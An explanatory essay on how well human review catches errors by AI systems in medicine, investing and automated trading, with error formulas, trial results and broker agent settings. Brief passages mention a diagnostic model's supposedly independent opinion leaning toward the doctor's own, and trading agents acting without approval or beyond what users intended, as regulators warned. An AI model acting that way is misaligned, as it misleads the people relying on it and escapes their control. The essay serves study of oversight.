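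A machine that is wrong in 5% of cases makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients. If a doctor reviews every recommendation, catches 60% of the errors and overturns 3% of the 950 correct recommendations, the review removes 30 errors and adds 28.5 on average. About 48 errors remain, so 1,000 reviews have prevented one or two. This doctor doesn't seem careless, but the benefit is small because the machine makes 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

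Review reduces errors only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if *e* is larger than *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this doctor the threshold is 0.03/0.63, or about 4.8%. The table shows the same doctor with better and worse machines.

| Machine's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors the doctor catches | Errors the doctor adds | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
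| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 29.4 | 37.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

Patients do better with a better machine in every row, but in the last two rows they would do better still if nobody reviewed its recommendations. Wilson and colleagues suggest that improved models may even lead to poorer outcomes. In the formula, this can happen only if the doctor's behaviour changes too. Suppose the machine's errors fall from 50 to 20, and the doctor stops catching any of them but still overturns 3% of the correct recommendations. The final number of errors is then 49.4, slightly more than before. If the doctor approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the final error rate is the same as the machine's.

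The formula counts all errors alike, which is a serious simplification. If each error the doctor catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one the doctor adds, review is worthwhile even in the last row, because catching six errors prevents more harm than adding 30 causes. This is roughly the case for a doctor who occasionally stops a potentially fatal drug and sometimes replaces the best treatment with the second-best. The values of *d* and *f* also depend on who reviews. Both must have been close to zero for the generalists in Mongolia who followed Watson for Oncology nearly every time.

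### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The combination did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The formula predicts this pattern, because a person reviewing a strong machine has few errors to catch and many correct outputs they could wrongly change.

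Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, and found much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people without it. But only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the individual figures are probably wrong. The overall pattern is more trustworthy because it matches the 2024 result, which came from almost entirely different studies.

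For a hospital deciding whether to buy software for its doctors, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and it favours buying. If the hospital is deciding whether a doctor must approve every recommendation, the comparison with the AI alone is more relevant, and it is much less favourable to review. "The better of the two" is a demanding standard, though, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the scores, while a hospital has to choose in advance and may choose wrongly.

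### Trials with language models

Doctors started testing large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work on written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a later trial on managing patients, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

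One possible reason was that doctors were bad at asking the model for help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to fix this with a version of GPT-4 that assessed the case itself, compared its assessment with the doctor's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. Seventy American doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference works, 82% if they gave their own answer before consulting the AI, and 85% if they consulted it from the start. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly better than the doctors who used it. The doctors scored higher with the AI, but there was still no sign that they improved on its answers.

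Treatment choices are closer to what Watson for Oncology did, but they are harder to score because a plan has many parts. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases based on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a certain test or starting a certain drug, for how much good or harm each would do. Then 101 American physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some without AI, some with GPT-5.4 and some with any tool they liked.

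Physicians wrote better plans with AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. According to the chat records, this was because physicians often left GPT-5.4's useful suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it suggested, their plans would have outscored both the ones they actually wrote and GPT-5.4 as they had used it, so they did know things that the AI had missed. In terms of the formula, the main problem was a high *f*, although here it took the form of dropping good advice, often without any sign that the physician had considered and rejected it.

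*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a comparison of the diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians, published in *Science* in October 2026. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test the two working together, so it gives a value for *e* (17% on the hard cases) but none for *d* or *f*. A physician who cannot find a rare diagnosis might still recognise it when the system proposes it, or might dismiss it as far-fetched.

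### Two trials in which the catches can be counted

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate all three numbers. In the study, 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. After answering, each physician saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, with links to its sources, and could change their own. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

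CORA was wrong in 92 of these decisions, and the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of them, so *d* was 34%. It was right in the other 644, but the physicians gave a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *f* was 10%. In nearly all of those 67, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. Physicians with CORA made 128 errors in total, compared with 92 for CORA alone and 215 for the physicians alone.

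*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases from images of lung tissue, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings done with AI, and the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those. Their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong in roughly 340 of the readings where the AI was right.

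| | Skin questions, Chanda and colleagues | Lung tissue, eight pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, correct | 70.8% | 83.2% |
| Machine alone, correct | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Doctors with the machine, correct | 82.6% | 91.7% |
| Machine's errors that doctors caught (*d*) | 34% | 22% |
| Correct outputs that doctors did not follow (*f*) | 10% | 7% |

In both trials the threshold *f*/(*d* + *f*) is a little under 25%, so review by the same doctors would have reduced the number of errors only if the machine had been wrong more often than that. This is only a rough guide, because doctors would surely trust such a bad machine less. Doctors in an experiment also usually have the same information as the machine. In a clinic they can examine the patient, ask about side effects and notice that a laboratory result belongs to somebody else, so they should catch more errors than they did in these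 trials.

### Automation bias

A low *d* does not prove automation bias, because doctors and machines may find the same cases hard. The lung pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 93 readings. They had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of these, and had switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 12.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the suggestions on screen and 62% without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see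 it and 39% if they could not, so they would probably have made many of these errors anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant in this small study, and the assistant's maker was involved in the research.

Other researchers plant wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled very experienced readers less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

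Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The other half, who were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

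However, the comparison group had good advice in the same three cases, and no group worked without AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from lacking good advice rather than following bad advice. The trial also didn't test whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

Doctors can also trust a machine too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a talk in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School reported on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its output did not improve their average performance because they gave it too little weight. In the skin and lung trials, too, doctors made more errors by not following correct outputs than by accepting wrong ones. Automation bias gets more attention, probably because a doctor who follows a machine into an obvious mistake makes a better story.

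In a trial of a chatbot that prepared assessments for specialists, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had received the assessments and those of doctors who had not. This also suggests that doctors weren't blindly copying the chatbot's conclusions. But the result would be the same if they had barely read the assessments, in which case they were not a useful check on the chatbot.

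### Why doctors miss errors

An "approve" button gives a doctor the power to stop a treatment. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective overseer also needs enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the right intentions. Working with a machine all day can weaken the doctor's knowledge of the situation and self-control.

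People agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own, an effect that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls anchoring. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before opening the scan will look for signs of pneumonia and may find enough to stop looking. Doctors may not notice this happening. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism were right in 62.5% of cases when their software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40% when it did not. They tended to feel more confident when using the software, but their confidence was unrelated to whether its suggestion was correct. A doctor who double-checks only when something feels wrong would therefore miss many of the software's errors.

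A real review takes nearly as long as doing the work. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent ten to twelve minutes on each case. At ten minutes a case, a doctor would need almost seven hours to review 40 recommendations in a day. A hospital that buys software to save time won't usually allow that much, so the doctor will end up skimming.

Even a doctor with enough time gets tired of warnings and requests that turn out not to matter, which hospitals call alert fatigue. Doctors who see many irrelevant drug warnings begin to dismiss warnings by habit, including the few important ones. Mitchell and colleagues call the same problem "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask for permission along the way).

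Rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking a treatment plan is a different task, so the exact numbers will not apply. But if doctors also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, *d* falls as the machine improves, and review loses value faster than in the table for the doctor with fixed habits.

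The slowest of these mechanisms is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the worse they are at taking over when it fails. In medicine, the best-known evidence is from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres that had begun to use AI to find polyps in the bowel. It looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

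Critics doubted that lost skill was the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than before it arrived. Since the AI should have increased detection, something else had probably changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done thousands of colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have become used to waiting for the AI to highlight a polyp, which would be a problem of attention and perhaps easier to reverse. The study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it is weak evidence of how much skill they lose.

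### Do the remedies work?

A good remedy raises *d* without raising *f* enough to cancel the benefit. Many proposals only make doctors trust the machine more, or less, in every case.

**Judging first.** If anchoring is the problem, having doctors record their own opinion before they see the machine's should help. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in the overall score, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This counts against the remedy, but not decisively. The AI was usually right, so doctors who relied on it more were bound to do well, and the trial included no planted errors to test which order protected better against mistakes. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, every physician answered before seeing CORA's answer, but when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they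 gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions also affects the AI's answer. Everett and colleagues noticed that when doctors pasted in their own assessment, the AI's supposedly independent opinion seemed to lean towards it. Such a second opinion is less useful than it appears, so the software should produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

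Citations let a doctor check a claim, and in the skin trial they also helped indicate whether CORA was right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians who checked the sources thought that one supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But a source that only seemed to support a wrong answer was harmful. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support CORA, and in 8 of 23 when one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because the answer had already convinced them. Still, an oncologist looking at the articles next to Watson's recommendations faced the same risk.

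Explanations have a similar record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. But *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Both results make sense if explanations mainly persuade people to accept the AI's recommendation, which would lower *f* when the recommendation is right and *d* when it is wrong.

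**Showing uncertainty.** The best direct evidence for any remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation that showed how likely it was to be right, based on ratings by three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

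The benefit could be much smaller in a hospital, where the machine may be wrong less often than in the trial, in which half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a warning light raises *d* from 40% to 60% but also makes doctors more suspicious in general, so that *f* rises from 2% to 5%. If the machine is wrong in half of 1,000 cases, the light prevents 100 errors and adds 15. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the light prevents 10 errors and adds 28 or 29. A light that is almost always green when the machine is right would avoid this problem, but it also has to turn red when the machine is wrong. Other language models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but miss ChatGPT's own mistakes because they make the same ones. Rajpurkar also reported that AI advice harmed radiologists' performance when the AI was uncertain, so it may sometimes be better to hide an uncertain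 recommendation than to label it.

Hospitals could give doctors less to review. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some breast screening programmes divide the work by case and let AI decide which mammograms need a second radiologist. Hospitals could also rotate reviewers and have doctors do some cases without the machine, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who oversee AI agents. Both steps seem sensible, but they rest more on general research about attention and skill than on trials with doctors.

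**Inserting known errors.** Airports insert pictures of weapons into luggage X-rays to keep screeners alert and to test them. A hospital could similarly add a few wrong recommendations to the doctor's queue and reveal each one as soon as the doctor has decided. This would make errors more common, which should help if the findings of Wolfe and colleagues apply. None of the trials above tested whether it helps doctors catch the machine's real errors.

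With this method, the hospital would at least learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which few hospitals know. With 50 planted errors, a measured *d* of 60% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points, and with 200, to within about 7. If a doctor approved a planted error, the software would have to withdraw it before it reached a patient. To estimate *f*, the hospital would also need other doctors to re-examine a sample of the recommendations that reviewers had overturned. The planted errors would have to resemble the machine's own, since doctors could otherwise learn to spot the planted errors and still miss the real ones.

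## Investors who decide with machine forecasts

Investors who use machine forecasts find it hard to learn when they should overrule the machine. They don't know whether a forecast was right until months later, and even then a careless forecast may have come true by luck. A hospital that plants an error in a doctor's queue as a test already knows the right answer.

### From data to the decision to sell

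Suppose the fund manager from the earlier example has not yet decided whether to sell the 200,000 shares, which now trade at $50. A program collects the company's reports, figures on its industry and data on the wider economy. A model uses these to forecast that the share price will be $46 in a year. Other software compares this with the forecasts for other companies and suggests selling. The manager can then sell all, some or none of the shares. The manager is in the loop, and the model provides decision support.

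The manager may know something that isn't in the data, for example from visiting a dozen of the company's shops and finding them full of customers. The situation may also have changed since the model's last update, for example because the company's main rival went bankrupt that morning. But managers also depart from forecasts for worse reasons, such as reluctance to sell at a loss or liking the chief executive after a pleasant lunch together.

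Even a manager who forecasts worse than the model can improve the result. Suppose the model's forecasts are typically off by *m* = 30% and the manager's by *h* = 40%, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate mix of the two gives the manager's forecast a weight of

*m*² / (*m*² + *h*²) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 36%

This mix is typically off by 24%, less than either forecast alone, because the errors partly cancel out. But if the manager gives their own view more than 72% of the weight, the mix is worse than the model alone. Giving the manager's view any weight also makes the forecast worse if the manager and the model tend to be wrong about the same companies, with a correlation of 0.75 or more between their errors.

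People seem to be bad at choosing this weight. In an experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's, and the weight they gave each depended only weakly on how informative it was (cited in Choi, Kim and colleagues, *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026).

### Analysts, an AI analyst and the two combined

Analysts at brokerage firms publish target prices, which are forecasts of a share's price in twelve months. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built an "AI analyst" to compete with them. It combined several machine learning methods and used data on the company, its industry and the economy, as well as the text of the company's disclosures, up to just before each analyst's forecast. It did not use the analysts' own forecasts. The sample contained 948,054 target prices from 11,341 analysts. Between 2001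 and 2018, the AI's forecast was closer to the actual price than the analyst's in 55.9% of cases.

That figure may slightly overstate the AI's performance, because Cao and colleagues write that they kept improving the model until they were confident it could beat analysts as a whole. If they judged the improvements by the same forecasts, some of the AI's lead is due to selection.

Most of the gap between analysts and the AI came from analysts' predictable biases. When the researchers used machine learning to estimate and remove these biases, the corrected forecasts beat the AI in 48.2% of cases, up from 44.2%, which closed about 69% of the gap to 50%. Analysts' incentives and habits therefore seem to have mattered more than the AI's ability to read more documents.

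Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's inputs. The combined model beat the AI alone in 55.8% of cases. It also avoided 76.3% of the analysts' extreme errors and 32.2% of the AI's. An error counted as extreme if it was larger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. Maryland Smith Research (2024) reports these shares as about 90% and 40% for the version of the paper published in 2024.

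So the analysts had knowledge that the AI's forecasts did not reflect. But this is weak evidence that a fund manager should overrule a model, because no analyst in the comparison saw the AI's forecast and corrected it. Instead, the machine learned from past data how much weight to give the analysts' views. In the terms of Natarajan and colleagues, the humans were in the machine's loop. A manager who overrules a forecast has to choose that weight personally, which people did badly in the experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues.

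One part of the study is closer to how people work with machines in practice. Some investment data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, are useful only after software has processed them. When such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the AI, mainly at brokerages that had hired people with AI skills. The researchers knew which analysts could have used the data, but not which ones did.

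Analysts did best with small companies whose shares seldom trade, companies close to financial distress, and companies whose value lies in things like patents and brands. The AI did best when there was a lot of public information. These patterns make sense, but at least one is unstable. In the abstract of an earlier version, Cao and colleagues wrote that the AI's advantage was greater for complex companies, but in the 2022 draft they associate complexity with an advantage for humans. A manager should be cautious about using such findings to decide when to overrule a model.

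Analysts have done better at forecasting companies' earnings. In data from 47 stock markets between 1985 and 2024, Ye found that machines had narrowed analysts' lead in short-term earnings forecasts but had not overtaken them. One possible reason is that a company's managers have some control over the earnings they report, while nobody controls the share price in the same way. An analyst who talks to the managers may learn what earnings figure they are aiming for.

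### Clients who follow part of the advice

Choi and colleagues tested how far ordinary investors follow AI advice. In spring 2024, they asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant chose a portfolio, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their choice. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and the other half saw a more cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models are now long out of date, but the participants knew only that an AI had produced the advice.

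After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolio. Nearly all of them moved towards it, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. A short explanation of the advice had no detectable effect on this share.

Moving halfway toward the AI's recommendation is reasonable for someone whose judgement is about as good as the AI's. But participants whose first portfolio was less efficient than the recommended one had the most to gain from following the advice. They changed their portfolios more, but did not end up significantly closer to the recommendation. Others wrongly believed that their own portfolio was clearly better than the AI's. They made changes as large as everyone else's, but fewer of those changes were toward the recommendation.

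The aggressive advice led people to take more risk, but the two groups' portfolios had no detectable difference in Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility). Every participant received some advice, so this comparison doesn't show whether advice was better than none.

A robo-adviser is a service that chooses and often manages a client's portfolio. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Rossi and Utkus in which robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted returns, especially for clients who had been poorly diversified. Less interference by clients or the quality of the advice could equally well explain the difference between these results and those of the Korean participants. Rossi and Utkus studied a specialised service, while the Korean participants received a single piece of advice from a general-purpose model.

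The advice also depends on which model a client asks. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, repeatedly gave three models a standard questionnaire about investment risk. Llama's answers were the most cautious, GPT's were the most aggressive and varied the most, and Gemini's were moderate and very consistent. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that advice from three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, implied similar attitudes to risk. The two studies asked different questions, however, so the newer models may not be more alike.

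The same model can give different recommendations when someone repeats a question exactly, according to *AI Financial Advice*. If one answer recommends putting 80% of a pension into shares and another recommends 50%, and clients carry over 37% of the difference into their own allocations, those allocations will differ by about 11 percentage points because the clients happened to get different answers.

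### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, which is a modest but valuable advantage. In any one year, luck typically moves the result by 6 points in either direction. Over *T* years, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 6/√*T* points. A common standard for ruling out luck is that the measured advantage should be at least twice this size:

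2 = 2 × 6/√*T*, so *T* = 36 years

Even after 36 years, the manager would have only about a 50% chance of meeting the standard, because bad luck could still push the measured advantage below 2 points. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 70 years. After five years, a manager with this much skill would still have a 23% chance of trailing the market, and about 23 of every 100 managers with no skill would have beaten it by at least 2 points a year.

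A fund that wants to know whether its manager should overrule the model can record what the model would have done and compare the two portfolios later. This removes the ups and downs that both portfolios share, but the effect of the overrides is also smaller. If the overrides add half a point a year and luck moves the yearly difference by 1.5 points, the fund again needs 36 years of results to tell whether they help.

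Counting individual decisions is faster. If the manager's choice turns out better than the model's in 55% of overrides, about 400 overrides are enough to meet the same standard, which takes eight years at 50 a year. But this assumes the overrides are independent, and 50 overrides that all depend on one hunch about interest rates are closer to a single bet. The large sample of target prices is less informative than its size suggests for the same reason, because many analysts forecast the same company's price over overlapping periods. Counting also ignores the size of gains and losses, so a manager could beat the model in 55% of overrides and still lose money on a few large mistakes.

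Forecasts also lose value as more people use them. If many funds have a model that forecasts a $50 share will rise to $60, their buying pushes the price up, and whoever buys at $58 can gain little. Cao and colleagues simulated a portfolio that bought shares when the AI's forecast was higher than the typical analyst's and bet against them when it was lower. The portfolio earned 0.75% to 1.14% a month more than a standard model of share returns would predict. But the simulation used historical prices, from a time when few investors had such a model and nobody traded on this one. The AI's lead over analysts also shrank as analysts gained new data and their employers invested in AI.

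Language models add another problem, since their training text may describe the period used to test them. A model trained on news from 2024 may "forecast" that year's best shares because its training text included them. Hiding the dates helps only partly, because the model may still identify a company from its products or figures. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their AI only information from before each forecast. The safest test uses events after the model's training ended, but developers replace their models so often that the test may cover only a few months of returns. That is too short a period to identify a modestly good model, though it can reveal a disastrous one.

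### What brokers offered their customers in 2026

Ordinary customers can now have an AI place trades as well as suggest them. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began letting technically skilled users connect outside AI agents in May 2026. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes the built-in agents the broker added in September, which use models from OpenAI and Anthropic and take instructions in plain English. By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents, and agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data.

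Whether a customer is in the loop often depends on a setting. Robinhood's built-in agents ask for approval of each trade by default, according to its *Put institutional power to work*. With outside agents, approval seems to depend on the customer's instructions. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has asked it to act without approval. Relying on instructions is a weaker safeguard than a check in the broker's own system, because an agent that misunderstood them might not ask.

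In June, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced its connection to Anthropic's Claude with the words "The Client Approves Every Trade". By late October the company was also advertising a service that trades without the customer approving each order (Interactive Brokers, *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*). To qualify, a customer must first approve at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks. The customer may learn from ten trades that an agent misreads instructions or gets quantities wrong, but will learn practically nothing about whether it chooses good shares. The trades may also make the customer too trusting, like the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues.

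Public, a smaller American broker, offers standing instructions. The customer describes a plan, the AI turns it into specific transactions, and the customer confirms them once. After that, according to Public's *Agentic Brokerage Disclosure*, the company does not alert the customer or wait for confirmation before a trade. An approved plan runs the same way every time, according to Public's *Agents*, although the conversation that produces it can vary. The customer therefore has to check the plan carefully before confirming it, since a misunderstanding would repeat with every trade.

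| Service and setting | What the customer does | Can a trade happen without the customer approving it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, standard connection | Reviews and submits each order | No | In the loop |
| Robinhood's built-in agent, default setting | Approves each trade | No | In the loop |
| Robinhood's agents, approvals off | Gives instructions and funds a separate account | Yes | On the loop |
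| Interactive Brokers, autonomous trading | Sets criteria and funds a separate part of the account | Yes | On the loop |
| Public's standing instructions | Confirms the plan once and can pause it | Yes, whenever the plan's conditions are met | In the loop for the plan, on the loop for the trades |

Describing customers as "on the loop" while they are asleep or at work overstates their control, because they could in principle stop the agent before a trade but will usually learn of the trade afterwards. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood's customers get a notification for every trade. If the agent doesn't ask first, this corresponds to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

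The table also does not show who chooses the investments. One of Robinhood's sample instructions for the agent is to buy $100 of a certain share whenever its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Another is to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. With approvals off, the agent trades on either instruction without the customer's approval. But in the first case, the customer has chosen the share, the amount and the condition, and the agent only has to watch the price. In the second, the AI makes the investment decision, so all the difficulties of measuring its skill apply.

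US regulators had not written separate rules for these agents when FINRA, which oversees American brokers, discussed them in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. It reminded firms that its existing rules still apply when they use AI. The Decoder reports that FINRA also warned of agents acting without human approval or going beyond what the user intended. Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was unclear how long-standing investor protections apply when a broker treats the agent as somebody else's tool.

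Customers who turn approvals off depend mostly on limits they set in advance. At Interactive Brokers, the agent can use only the cash in its own part of the account, and it cannot borrow money or bet on falling prices by selling shares it doesn't own. These limits apply even when nobody is watching, but stopping the agent in the middle of a mistake is harder. Robinhood warns that AI strategies may move quickly and be difficult to stop in real time. At Interactive Brokers, revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel the orders it has already placed, so a customer who disconnects the agent may still end up buying the shares it ordered.

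## How automated trading divides the work between people and programs

Professional traders now rarely work without algorithms, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. A trading firm in the EU must be able to cancel all its open orders immediately, whereas a private customer who disconnects an AI agent can find that the agent's orders are still open. The firm also needs other controls, because a program may make thousands of bad trades before anyone cancels its orders.

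### The path of an order

Suppose the fund manager has decided to sell the 200,000 shares at about $50 each. The manager passes the order to a trader, who picks a selling strategy and sets its limits, such as finishing by the end of the day and never selling below $49. A program then splits the sale, which traders call the parent order, into many small child orders. Buyers who saw 200,000 shares for sale at once would lower their bids. The simplest strategy sells equal amounts at equal intervals. Another common one sells more when others are trading more. The program also sets the price of each child order and picks the exchange.

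Before a child order leaves the firm, software checks its price and size. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, found in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that many British firms run these checks on an internal server, so an order that fails cannot get out. While the program sells, the trader and a separate risk team watch for alerts.

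Under EU law, trading is algorithmic if a program sets even one feature of the orders, even if a trader approves each one. ESMA writes that a person's approval does not change the fact that a program chose the price or the quantity, though it acknowledges that some firms may argue otherwise. Software that only points out an opportunity doesn't count unless an algorithm then carries out the trade. A program that only chooses the exchange doesn't count either.

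Trading can therefore count as algorithmic even when a person must approve each order. That person is in the loop by the causal test, but the firm still needs all the controls that the law prescribes for algorithms. This requirement seems right, given how often doctors approve wrong recommendations. A trader who clicks through several hundred prices in a day will probably miss a wrong one.

### Why nobody approves each order

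If the program sells 300 shares at a time, it needs 667 child orders. The main trading session in the United States lasts six and a half hours, so the program would send one order every 35 seconds, and a trader could just about approve them all. But a program usually changes an order's price several times before it finds a buyer. With ten changes per order, the trader would have to approve an order or a price change every three or four seconds. A trader who oversees 20 such sales at once would get about six requests a second.

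The delay would also make the orders worse. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, and several seconds to read an order and judge it. The fastest programs react to a new price in well under a millisecond. If the price rises while the trader is reading an order to sell, another firm's program can buy the shares at the old, lower price as soon as the trader approves the order. High-frequency traders, who use very fast programs to place large numbers of orders, accounted for about 80% of the trading volume in a sample of shares on Euronext Paris, according to *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (2026).

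### Programs that also choose the trade

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, contains the main EU rules for trading programs. It distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which carry out a trade after a person or program has decided on it.

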